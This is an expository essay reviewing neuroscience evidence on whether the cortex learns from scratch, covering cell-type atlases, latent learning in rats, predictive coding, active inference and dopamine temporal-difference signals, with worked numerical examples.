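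The evidence he cites comes from Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*. They took tissue from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and measured which genes were active in 4,388,420 cell nuclei. A computer sorted the nuclei by gene activity into 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. To compare regions, they counted how many cell types it took to account for 95% of the mapped spots in each structure. The midbrain had the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the two lower parts of the brainstem.

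Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a second atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. They sorted about 4 million mouse cells into 5,322 clusters. The excitatory neurons of the entire cortex, including the hippocampus, accounted for only 517 of these, while a group made up of the hypothalamus and some closely related regions had 1,404. However, they also found that the neuron types in the upper part of the brain differ greatly from one another, while the more numerous types in the lower part are closely related. The Steering Subsystem therefore seems to have more neuron types but less variety among them.

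Marblestone's prediction deserves credit, since the counts could easily have contradicted it. But a count of cell types can't show whether a circuit is useful before learning. Thousands of types could serve one elaborate learning system, and a few could form a useful reflex if evolution had connected them well. The excitatory neurons of the thalamus and the habenula, a small region beside it, make up only 148 clusters in the second atlas, but Byrnes doesn't think either region learns entirely from scratch. The atlases are at best indirect evidence about how much a newborn's cortex can do.

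### The case for innate knowledge

The best-known argument against relying so heavily on learning comes from the neuroscientist Tony Zador's 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning*. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without being taught. Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured connections. He agreed that the genome is too small to list those connections, so he thought it must contain compact rules for building them. In his view, this "genomic bottleneck" keeps only the most useful wiring.

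Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single unit. The colt would be a counterexample only if its cortex, striatum or cerebellum had to guide its first steps without any earlier learning, since Byrnes already expects the brainstem to have working circuits for movement at birth. Wiring rules are a more serious problem for him. A rule such as "connect to the nearest cell of type X" takes up little room in a genome but can wire millions of cells in a non-random way. If such rules make the newborn cortex useful, Byrnes is wrong, however small the genome is.

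Developmental psychologists have made a related argument from studies of human infants. According to the *core knowledge* view, associated with Elizabeth Spelke, babies are born with some understanding of objects, numbers and other people. In a typical experiment, infants a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as if surprised.

To judge whether a result like this contradicts his hypothesis, Byrnes asks whether the effect is real, whether the infant could have learned it, and which part of the brain produced it. Some famous effects are doubtful. For example, many books report that newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, but they may not be copying, because they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, so most looking-time studies are compatible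 with learning from scratch, although the learning would have to be fast.

Byrnes's third question matters most for newborns. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who concluded that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. This removes many apparent counterexamples, but the newborn cortex might still contain a good innate model of objects, even if that model can't yet affect behaviour. A fair test would be whether the cortex does well when it first takes control, before it has practised.

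The hypothesis can more easily accommodate differences between cortical areas. Makin and Krakauer argue that genes largely fix the layout of the cortex, including which patch handles which part of the body. Byrnes allows for this because wiring that brings signals from the hand to one patch doesn't determine what the patch does with them. He also accepts a 2016 map that divides the human cortex into 180 areas. But he can't accept that any area produces helpful outputs before it has learned anything.

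Activity before birth makes that difficult to test. Long before a young animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina and into the brain. Byrnes suggests these waves could serve as practice data for the cortex. If so, a cortex that is useful at birth may still have learned from scratch, and "useless at birth" is only shorthand. This position is reasonable, but it lets him explain away almost any ability found in a newborn.

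To get around this, experimenters have to remove the activity and see what develops without it. Sharma and colleagues cite work in which the visual cortex still formed strips that respond mainly to one eye or the other, even though the retinas had sent no signals since an early stage of development. Sorting inputs by eye is a matter of wiring, so Byrnes can accept this result too. His view would be harder to defend if neurons developed a preference for lines at particular angles with no activity to learn from, and the animal could use those neurons straight away.

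### Evolution as training, or the genome as source code

Some people who compare brains with machine learning say that evolution "pretrained" the brain, meaning that evolution is the long training run and a lifetime only adjusts the result. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to source code. A lifetime is then the training run, and evolution corresponds to the programmers.

| | Evolution as the training run | Genome as the source code |
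|---|---|---|
| Genome | Compressed results of training | Learning algorithm, architecture, reflexes and rewards |
| Newborn's cortex | A trained network | An untrained network |
| Lifetime | Fine-tuning | The training run |
| What someone copying the brain needs | The learning algorithm and the knowledge evolution built up | The learning algorithm, architecture and a suitable source of reward |

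Estimates of how much training a copy would need depend heavily on whether evolution or a lifetime counts as the training run. Evolution drew on the experience of countless animals over hundreds of millions of years. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 420 million seconds of experience by the age of twenty, and if a lifetime was the training run, an engineer with the right source code might need no more than that.

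The division between what is learned and what evolution supplies also affects how much people would have to discover about the brain to build *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that uses the brain's main principles of learning and planning. A trained network is full of complicated structure that no human designed, but the algorithm that produced it can be quite short. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* concludes that the brain's learning algorithms should be much easier to reverse-engineer than what they have learned. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished* similarly compares learning enough about the brain to build brain-like AGI to learning how to train an image-recognition network, which is much easier than understanding everything inside a trained one.

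Byrnes also argues that the learning algorithm must be fairly simple because it has to work on almost anything. People invented quantum mechanics, which was no use to their ancestors. He can see how a learner might invent it by starting from broad assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of smaller things, but not how a huge collection of special tricks could. This is a good argument that the brain has a general learning algorithm, but a weaker one that the algorithm starts with nothing, because a general learner with a few innate ideas about objects and numbers could also have invented quantum mechanics.

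The two comparisons differ less than they first appear to. Whatever evolution learned had to fit into the same genome of under a gigabyte, which limits how much innate knowledge anyone would have to recover. Even simple source code may be hard to find, and Byrnes says that understanding the Learning Subsystem well enough could take five, twenty or a hundred years. If the cortex does have some innate knowledge, engineers might not need to find all of it, because they could train their system for longer and let it learn the same things from data.

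## The world model and how prediction trains it

If the cortex starts with nothing, it needs a lot of feedback, and reward doesn't provide much. A rat that runs through a maze once a day and eats at the end gets one reward a day. But it sees, smells and touches things the whole way, and it could try to predict each of those sensations. A brain that learns from such predictions can learn about a place before anything good or bad has happened there.

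### Actions never taken

A rat that has often found food after turning left can store that association and make good use of it. A *world model* must also predict the results of actions the rat has never taken, such as where it would end up if it followed a path that an experimenter built this morning.

In 1946 the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues tested rats on almost exactly that question. The rats first learned to reach food by crossing a round table and following a path with several right-angled turns. The experimenters then blocked that path and added 18 new ones radiating from the table. One pointed almost straight at where the food had been, and 19 of 53 rats ran to the end of it. Only 9 took the next most popular path.

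This became famous as evidence that rats have a "cognitive map", but later experimenters have mostly failed to repeat it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. The animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, they preferred paths next to the one they had learned.

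Tolman's experiment also had a lamp behind the food, so the rats could have learned to head for the light. If a rat chose one of the six shorter paths, which led away from the food, the experimenters ignored that choice and counted its next one. Duvelle and Grieves don't think these quirks fully explain why later results were so different.

A rat that misses the shortcut may still have a world model. The model-based rat that found a closed door could replan if it knew which junction each turn led to, even without knowing the straight-line direction to the food. Tolman thought that some maps in a rat's brain were narrow "strip maps" of this kind.

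Mathis (2024), in *Adaptive Intelligence*, describes mice that did better on a different sort of new problem. They had to visit four reward sites in a repeating order on a grid of nine places. The sites changed between tasks, but they always formed a loop. After practising on several layouts, the mice could use the loop on their first trial with a new layout. Remembering which moves had led to rewards before wouldn't have been enough, because the sites had moved.

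### The next moment as the correct answer

In *self-supervised learning*, a program predicts one part of its data from another part, so the data already contain the correct answers. An animal's brain could do this by predicting the animal's next sensations from its current ones and the movement it is about to make. A moment later, the brain would compare the prediction with the actual sensations and adjust its synapses to make the error smaller next time.

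Learning from prediction is much like the supervised learning that Doya assigned to the cerebellum, except that nobody has to supply the answers. It also gives far more detailed feedback than reward does. If a thousand cells in the eye send signals to the brain, each moment can bring a thousand separate corrections. A reward is only one number, and the brain has to work out which of its many synapses were responsible for it.

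A world model must predict what actions will do, and a brain can make good predictions without learning this. Someone who only watches a barometer will learn that rain tends to follow when the needle drops, and might conclude that pushing the needle down would make it rain. She has to push it to find out that it doesn't. To learn what its actions do, a brain must therefore base its predictions partly on those actions, and try enough of them to tell causes from correlations.

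### Mazes without food

The best-known evidence that animals learn without reward is an experiment that Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. They put three groups of hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. The third group found food only from day 11 on.

The rats that never found food improved only a little. The curves in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* show the always-fed rats making steadily fewer errors over the experiment's 17 days. The late-fed rats performed like the unfed group until day 11, but their errors dropped sharply on day 12, their first run after finding food. According to *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory for events, they caught up with the always-fed rats and then ran the maze even faster. This is *latent learning*, which doesn't show in an animal's behaviour until the animal has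 a reason to use it.

A simple model-free learner can't do this. After ten days without food, all its stored values would be zero, and once it found food, the updates would reach only one junction further back through the maze on each run. Some model-free methods credit every turn on a successful run at once, but they should have helped the always-fed rats just as much after their first meal. Those rats improved gradually, so the late-fed rats must have learned something during the ten days without food.

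*Tell me why* suggests that the unfed rats improved slightly because getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. If so, the late-fed rats might have been learning the route in a model-free way all along, but with little reason to hurry.

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt later ruled out this explanation in a simpler, Y-shaped maze, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Their rats were neither hungry nor thirsty during training, and went down each arm twice a day for a week. After every run, the experimenters returned them to a cage with other rats, so both arms led to the same small reward. The experimenters then made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right, while the thirsty rats did the opposite. They must have learned where the food and water were during training, before they needed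 either.

Mice can also learn quickly after they explore. In an experiment that Mathis describes, mice wandered freely through a labyrinth and then learned the way to a water spout in about ten tries, roughly a thousand times faster than mice learn standard two-choice laboratory tasks. Much of the difference may exist because running through tunnels comes more naturally to mice than those tasks do.

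### Two tones and a sugar pellet

In *sensory preconditioning*, an animal learns that one neutral cue follows another, and later uses this to predict a reward. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* (Hart, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) used four cues, A to D, in three stages.

| Stage | Cues | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioning, 2 sessions | A followed by B; C followed by D; 12 pairings of each | None |
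| Conditioning, 6 sessions | B alone; D alone | Sugar pellets with B only |
| Test | A alone; C alone | None |

In the test, ordinary rats went to the food cup more during A than during C. They had never received food with either, so they must have combined two facts they had learned at different times: that B follows A, and that food comes with B.

Hart and colleagues also tested 21 rats in which they could switch off the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes. They used a virus to give neurons there a light-sensitive protein, then shone light to silence them whenever the paired cues came on during the first stage. These rats later learned as well as the others that B meant food, but they responded no more to A than to C. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference* had already shown, using recordings, that neurons in this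 area pick up the link between paired sounds before any food appears. The two experiments suggest that this part of the cortex helps to build the model as well as use it.

A might instead have acquired a value of its own during conditioning, for example if hearing B reminded the rats of A just as the food arrived. To test this, Hart and colleagues let some of the ordinary rats eat the pellets and then gave them an injection that made them ill. When these rats next heard A, they went to the food cup less than rats that had become ill a day after eating. If A had acquired a stored value, the illness should have left at least part of the response intact. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, found that rats wouldn't work to hear a cue like A, although they would work to hear one paired directly with food.

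The effect is rather fragile. The difference between A and C in Hart and colleagues' ordinary rats only just reached statistical significance. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* also reports that rats responded less to A after 48 pairings than after the usual 12. If the rats were only building a model, more pairings should have improved it. They may also have been learning that no food follows either sound.

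Chaining two associations is a very small part of what a world model does. The rats didn't have to act during the first stage of the preconditioning experiment, so it can't show that they knew what their own actions would change. The Y-maze is better evidence of that knowledge, though preconditioning is better evidence that animals combine separately learned facts.

### Predictive coding, with two points of light

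*Predictive coding* is a theory of how the cortex could learn from its errors. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known version in 1999, as a model of vision. Higher layers of the network predict the activity of lower layers and send these predictions down. Lower layers send back only the difference between the predicted and actual activity. *Adaptation of the inferior temporal neurons and efficient visual processing* recounts that after Rao and Ballard trained their network on natural images, its units responded to patterns much like those that excite neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes.

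In a simplified layer with one higher cell, the cell has activity *r* and predicts each input *x* through a weight *w*. The error at input *i* is

$$e_i = x_i - w_i r$$

The errors first change the cell's activity, and then, more slowly, its weights:

$$\Delta r = \kappa \sum_i w_i e_i \qquad\qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\, e_i\, r$$

Here κ (kappa) and η (eta) set the size of each step. The full model also pulls *r* toward whatever the next layer up predicts.

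Suppose the cell predicts the brightness of two neighbouring points. Both weights are 0.5 and its activity is 0.8, so it predicts 0.4 for each point. The actual values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the errors are +0.4 and −0.2. With κ = 2, the activity rises by 2 × (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2 to 1. The cell now predicts 0.5 for each point, and the errors are +0.3 and −0.3.

The cell's prediction is too low at one point and too high by the same amount at the other, so changing its activity further won't help and the weights have to change. With η = 0.5, they become 0.65 and 0.35. The next time the same pattern appears and the cell's activity is 1, the errors will be only +0.15 and −0.15. The cell is learning to predict a bright point beside a dark one, and each weight's change depends only on the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other.

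This network predicts the picture it is currently receiving. To learn a world model, it would have to predict the next picture and take the animal's movements into account. It also gives every error the same weight, even though errors are less reliable when the input is unclear, as in fog. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* (Shipp, 2024) describes "precision" neurons that would adjust the weight of errors according to their reliability, in addition to the neurons that carry predictions and errors.

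### Looking for the errors

A neuron can't fire a negative number of times, so many versions of the theory use separate cells for positive errors, when there is more input than expected, and negative errors, when there is less. Researchers have often looked for these cells by playing the same tone repeatedly and then playing a different one. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* explains that the response to the different tone is hard to interpret because it mixes an ordinary response to a sound with a positive error for the tone that arrived and a negative error for the one that didn't.

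Leaving out a tone avoids much of this confusion, because there is no new sound for a neuron to respond to. In that study, neurons encoding negative errors did respond when an expected sound was missing. This is good evidence for the theory, though a circuit that had only synchronized with the tones might also fire when one is missing. *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors* makes the more general point that different mechanisms can produce similar responses to a mismatch.

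A weaker response to something familiar is even harder to interpret. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, respond less when a picture is repeated. This should happen if they signal prediction errors, because the picture becomes more predictable, but it should also happen if they are just fatigued.

Recordings of neural responses to mismatches between movement and vision come closer to testing a world model. Mathis cites neurons in the visual cortex that respond when an experimenter disrupts the visual feedback an animal expects. For example, a running mouse should see its surroundings stream past, and some neurons fire if that visual motion suddenly stops. This prediction has to account for the mouse's own running. Researchers have since found similar prediction errors in areas that handle touch and movement, and in frontal cortex.

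Error signals also appear in places where Rao and Ballard's model has none. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in the striatum of 14 rats during sensory preconditioning. At first, every cue produced a burst of dopamine. The bursts shrank as the pairings went on, but faster for B and D, which the rats could now predict, than for A and C. In another five rats, the experimenters then reversed the order without warning, so that B came before A and D before C, and the bursts to B and D returned at once.

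Ordinary habituation can't easily explain that return, since the rats had heard B and D just as often as A and C. The result supports learning from prediction errors without reward, but not predictive coding in particular. Costa and colleagues measured dopamine in only two parts of the striatum, and a dopamine burst there can't show how the cortex corrects its own predictions.

Within the cortex, predictions and errors seem less clearly divided between separate groups of neurons. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* places error neurons in the upper layers and prediction neurons in the deeper layer 5. But it also cites an analysis in which layer 5 neurons behaved as if errors strongly influenced them. The model can explain this if those neurons carry a mixture of predictions and errors. That may well be correct, but it makes recordings from layer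 5 a weak test of the model.

### Active inference

In predictive coding, the brain reduces an error by changing its prediction. In active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed and Sennesh builds on, the brain can also reduce the error by acting. If it predicts that the hand is on a cup while the hand is still on the table, moving the hand to the cup removes the error. Spinal reflexes could carry out the movement, since they already correct differences between a muscle's actual and intended length.

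Preferences enter as *prior expectations*: before it has any evidence, the animal gives a high probability to the sensations that go with staying alive. The theory therefore needs no separate reward. A common version scores an action *a* by

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln P(o)\bigr] - \text{information gain}$$

and picks the action with the lowest score. Here *o* is what the animal will observe if it takes the action, and *P(o)* is the probability its prior gives to that observation. The first term is the surprise it should expect. The second rewards actions that would teach it something about its surroundings.

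Suppose an animal's prior gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Being warm then has a surprise of 0.11, and being cold 2.30. If the animal walks to a fire, it has a 95% chance of being warm, so its expected surprise is 0.22. If it stays put, the chance is 20%, and its expected surprise is 1.86. It therefore walks to the fire, unless it would learn a great deal by staying.

A reinforcement learner with a world model would make the same choice if its rewards were −0.11 for warmth and −2.30 for cold, so the prior acts as a reward function. The information term doesn't distinguish the theories either, since a reinforcement learner can have a bonus for exploring, like the agent that found the shortcut in Sutton and Barto's maze. An experimenter who watches only the animal's choices can translate almost any active inference account into a reinforcement learning account, and nobody seems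 to have done an experiment that distinguishes the two theories in general.

The versions that treat expecting and wanting as the same thing should be easier to test. In Hart and colleagues' experiment, rats lost interest in the food cup after the pellets had made them ill. If wanting the pellets is the same as expecting them, the rats must have stopped expecting them too. An experimenter could check by withholding the pellets after the usual cue and looking for an error signal. A strong signal would mean that the rats still expected pellets they no longer wanted. That would refute the versions that equate expecting with wanting, but not Sennesh and colleagues' theory, which already separates the two.

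### The missing learning rule

Even if prediction errors train the cortex, nobody knows exactly how they change its synapses. The difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out how much each of a vast number of synapses contributed to an error. Artificial networks mostly solve it with *backpropagation*, an algorithm that starts from the error at the output and works backward through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error.

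Suppose a signal of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 and then a weight of 2, so the output is 1. If the output should have been 1.5, the error is 0.5. The second weight doubles the effect of any change to the first, so backpropagation doubles the correction to the first weight. A computer can look up the second weight to do this, but in the brain there is no obvious way for information about a synapse's strength to reach synapses earlier in the chain.

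Predictive coding avoids part of this problem by giving each layer its own errors. But in the formula for Δ*r*, errors still travel up through the same weights that carry predictions down. In a brain, the upward and downward connections would be different synapses on different cells, and something would have to keep their strengths matched.

The models also differ on where the brain calculates its errors. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes that dedicated neurons calculate them. Researchers should be able to recognise these neurons because they become less active as the animal learns. In rival models, a single neuron compares two signals that arrive on different branches, with help from nearby inhibitory neurons. Its overall firing need not look like an error, so failing to find error neurons would count against only the first design.

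Brain-machine interfaces let researchers study credit assignment more directly, because the experimenter decides which neurons control the outcome. Mathis describes an experiment in which mice earned rewards by changing the activity of chosen neurons in the cortex. The mice learned faster when those neurons sent axons toward the brainstem and spinal cord than when they connected mainly with other parts of the forebrain. The brain is evidently better at assigning credit to some of its cells than to others, perhaps because the cells receive different inputs. A learning rule for the cortex would have to account for this difference.

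## The value function and the dopamine signal that updates it

An animal also has to assign credit over time. A rat may make its one important turn half a minute before it eats, and it does plenty of irrelevant things in between. If it waited for the food before learning anything, it would need a detailed memory of the whole run. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by correcting the estimated value of each state using the estimated value of the next.

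### How the error moves to the cue

If an agent's values satisfy the Bellman equation, each state is worth, on average, the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The temporal-difference error measures how far a single step departs from this:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

This is the reward prediction error that Doya wrote down, with the time labels shifted by one step. The agent uses it to correct its estimate:

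$$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learning rate α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. For the model-free rat in the maze it was a quarter.

Suppose an animal hears a tone (A), then reaches the moment just before food (B), then gets a reward of 1, which ends the trial. Let γ be 1, α be 0.5, and all values start at 0. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so assume that the value of waiting for it stays at 0.

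On the first trial, the step from A to B produces no error, because both are worth 0. The food then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(B) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from A, worth 0, to B, now worth 0.5, produces an error of 0.5 before the food arrives, so V(A) rises to 0.25. The food then produces an error of only 0.5, and V(B) rises to 0.75.

| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error from A to B | Error at the reward | V(A) afterwards | V(B) afterwards |
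|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next trial, no reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The errors in each row add up to the reward on that trial. Learning changes only their timing, and they end up at the tone because nothing predicts the tone. If the experimenter then withholds the food, the error is −1 when the food should have come. V(A) doesn't change on that trial, but on the next one the step from A to B produces an error of −0.5 and V(A) falls too.

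### Monkeys, juice and a small light

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this algorithm with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light.

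These three results match the first row and the last two rows of the table. The 2026 review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* calls the 1997 paper a landmark and says that the fit between the neurons and the theory still impresses newcomers.

The signal looks like a single number in other ways too. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded, and they responded in much the same way to apple and to juice. Their responses therefore didn't indicate what the monkey had received, only how it compared with what the monkey expected. Schultz and colleagues recognized that this might not be enough, since an animal with only this signal could learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Puffs of air to the hand didn't produce these bursts, so the brain may learn about punishments partly by other means.

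Timing was a harder problem. To predict when the juice would come, the model needed a separate signal, with its own adjustable weight, for each delay after the light. Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain tracks such delays. They also reported that when the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again, but their firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late.

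A learner that tracks only the time since the light should show a dip in both cases. After an early drop of juice, it would still be in a state worth 1, and at the usual time it would move to a state worth 0 with no reward to make up the difference. The monkeys had apparently worked out that no second drop was coming. To make the algorithm fit, a theorist has to specify which states the animal thinks it is in, and much of the later argument about dopamine is about how to do this.

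### Creating an error with light

The recordings can't show that dopamine bursts cause learning, but *blocking* is a good way to test whether they do. If a tone already predicts sugar, and an experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the same sugar, the animal learns little about the light. Temporal-difference learning explains this by adding the predictions from the two cues. The tone already predicts all of the sugar, so no error is left to change the light's value.

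Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) created a prediction error artificially in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. They trained rats for 14 or 15 sessions to expect sugar water during a sound. Then, for four days, they presented the sound together with a flashing light and used a light-sensitive protein to make dopamine neurons fire for one second with each delivery of sugar water. A day later, they presented the flashing light alone, without sugar water or stimulation.

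On the first test trial, these rats spent more time at the sugar port during the light than either of two control groups, one that lacked the protein and one that had received the stimulation between trials. The effect wasn't very robust. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

In a second experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with plain water. Rats normally lose interest quickly when this happens, but rats that received dopamine stimulation with the water kept responding to the cue much more than controls did. The same happened when the rats got nothing to drink. Some of the difference remained a day later, without any stimulation.

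When the experimenters paired the stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water, the rats didn't come to prefer that flavour, which suggests that the stimulation didn't just make the sugar nicer. It is harder to rule out that the stimulation was a separate reward, because rats would also poke their noses into a hole to switch it on. Steinberg and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the rats would have had to keep separate prediction errors for the sugar and the stimulation. But an animal that keeps a separate prediction error for each cue wouldn't show blocking.

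The brain also seems to have wiring that could calculate the error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes a loop between midbrain dopamine neurons and cells in part of the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum. A burst of dopamine there strengthens the cells' responses to whatever the animal sensed just before. The cells in turn drive the dopamine neurons, which respond mainly to changes in the cells' activity. When the experimenters stimulated the cells steadily, dopamine settled below its starting level, and faster stimulation made it settle even lower.

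The formula predicts that last detail. If the value stays at 10, γ is 0.9 and no reward comes, the error at every step is 9 − 10 = −1. At a steady value of 20, it is −2. A circuit that only detected change would return to zero. The experiment is strong evidence that this circuit can calculate a temporal-difference error, though an animal might still learn some things in another way.

### Optimists and pessimists

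In the 1997 model, every dopamine neuron signals the same error in the same prediction of average reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) borrows a different idea from AI research, where some agents learn the whole range of possible rewards as well as the average.

A simple way to do this is to give each predictor one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones. Suppose a cue leads to either no juice or 10 drops, with equal probability. A predictor that learns equally fast from both kinds of error settles around 5. If its rate is 0.15 for positive errors and 0.05 for negative ones, it settles around 7.5, where a positive error of 2.5 and a negative error of 7.5 move it equally far in opposite directions. With the two rates swapped, it settles around 2.5.

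If another cue always leads to 5 drops, all three predictors settle at 5. The two cues have the same average reward, but an animal with several predictors can tell which cue's reward varies.

Experimenters can test this. If the first cue brings 6 drops, the error is +3.5 for the pessimistic predictor and −1.5 for the optimistic one, so the same reward should make some dopamine neurons fire faster and others slower. The neurons that fire faster only after a large reward should also react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones.

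Recordings from single neurons in the mouse ventral tegmental area supported this, and Dabney and colleagues called the evidence strong. If the neurons differed only in their general sensitivity to reward, there would be no reason to expect the two properties to be correlated.

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found the same relationship in single neurons of the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner side of the frontal lobe. These neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, which tests the theory more directly than the strength of their responses does. The optimistic and pessimistic neurons might be in different pathways. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* simulates a brain that keeps one set of values in the direct pathway through the basal ganglia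 and another in the indirect pathway.

### Many discount rates

Dopamine neurons also seem to differ in how much they discount future rewards. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded from mice in two tasks and estimated a discount factor γ for each neuron, finding that it varied widely. Masset (2023), in a workshop version of the paper, reported that neurons with a high γ in one task tended to have a high γ in the other, so the differences are at least partly due to the cells themselves. According to Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, researchers had previously assumed this kind of variation was noise.

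An agent that computes values with more than one discount factor can separate how large a reward is from how soon it will come. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step and a reward of 13.7 on the sixth step both have a present value of about 8.1, so an agent with only that γ can't tell them apart by their values. An agent that also computes values at γ = 0.5 can, because the first reward is then worth 2.5 and the second 0.43.

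The idea also explains why people and animals usually discount *hyperbolically*, meaning that early delays reduce a reward's value by a larger fraction than later ones. With a single γ, every step of delay would reduce the value by the same fraction. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) showed in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* that a group of learners with different discount factors discounts hyperbolically as a whole. If one learner uses a γ of 0.5 and another uses 0.9, the first step of delay reduces their average value by 30%, but the eleventh reduces it by only about 10%, because by then the learner with the lower γ contributes almost nothing.

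Time horizons vary partly by brain region. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum and found the longest horizon in the ventral part and the shortest in the dorsolateral part. A rat could then use long-horizon values to decide whether a place is worth staying in and short-horizon values to get a sequence of movements right.

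Both extensions leave the updating rule almost unchanged and replace a single value with many. Sennesh is right that the brain doesn't seem to maximise one discounted sum, but these neurons do discount, so they aren't evidence for his average-cost theory either.

### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong and colleagues, 2022) poses a more direct challenge with its "causal association" account, which proposes that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. For example, a child who gets an ice cream remembers hearing the van's bell just before. A forward-looking learner would need a prediction for every sound in the street, even though almost none of them lead to ice cream.

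Suppose the child hears the bell 40 times, gets an ice cream after 10 of them, and never gets one without the bell. Looking back, she finds that the bell came before 100% of the ice creams. To forecast how often the bell will bring ice cream, she multiplies this by the ratio of ice creams to bells, 10/40, and gets 25%. This is the same forecast a forward-looking learner would make, but she has to learn only when an ice cream arrives. On this account, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning.

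In one test, Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times, and the dopamine response grew as the mice gained experience. On the usual account, the response should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. A defender of that account could explain the growth by adding an assumption to the theory, that the mice were getting better at noticing the sugar.

Most of the later argument concerns experiments that weaken the link between a cue and a reward without changing what follows the cue. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice to expect a reward after a cue and then added extra rewards at other times. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank, but neither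 changed when a different cue preceded the extra rewards.

The retrospective account cannot easily explain this, because in both cases the original cue comes before a smaller share of the rewards. A temporal-difference learner can produce the result if the waiting period has its own value. In the worked example, that value was 0, so a tone worth 1 produced an error of 1. If rewards start arriving during the wait and raise its value to 0.4, the tone produces an error of only 0.6. When another cue announces the extra rewards, much of the credit can go to that cue.

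*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published with the study, argues that the mice's dopamine matched an error calculated from *belief states*, the animal's estimates of what is happening and when. This would also explain why the monkeys' neurons didn't dip after early juice. But belief states also make it easier to fit the theory to awkward results, because a theorist can choose them after seeing the data.

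In January 2026, supporters of the retrospective account replied with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which points out that animals often come to treat two cues as equivalent if both lead to the same reward. If the mice did this, every announced reward still came after "one of those cues", which would have protected the original association. The objection is fair, but it needs evidence that the mice treated the cues as equivalent. An experimenter could test this by changing what follows one cue and seeing whether the mice respond differently to the other.

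A result from February 2026 is harder to explain with the standard account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that when rewards come ten times further apart, animals learn about ten times as much from each one. The total time the animals needed to learn stayed the same, even though the number of experiences varied twentyfold.

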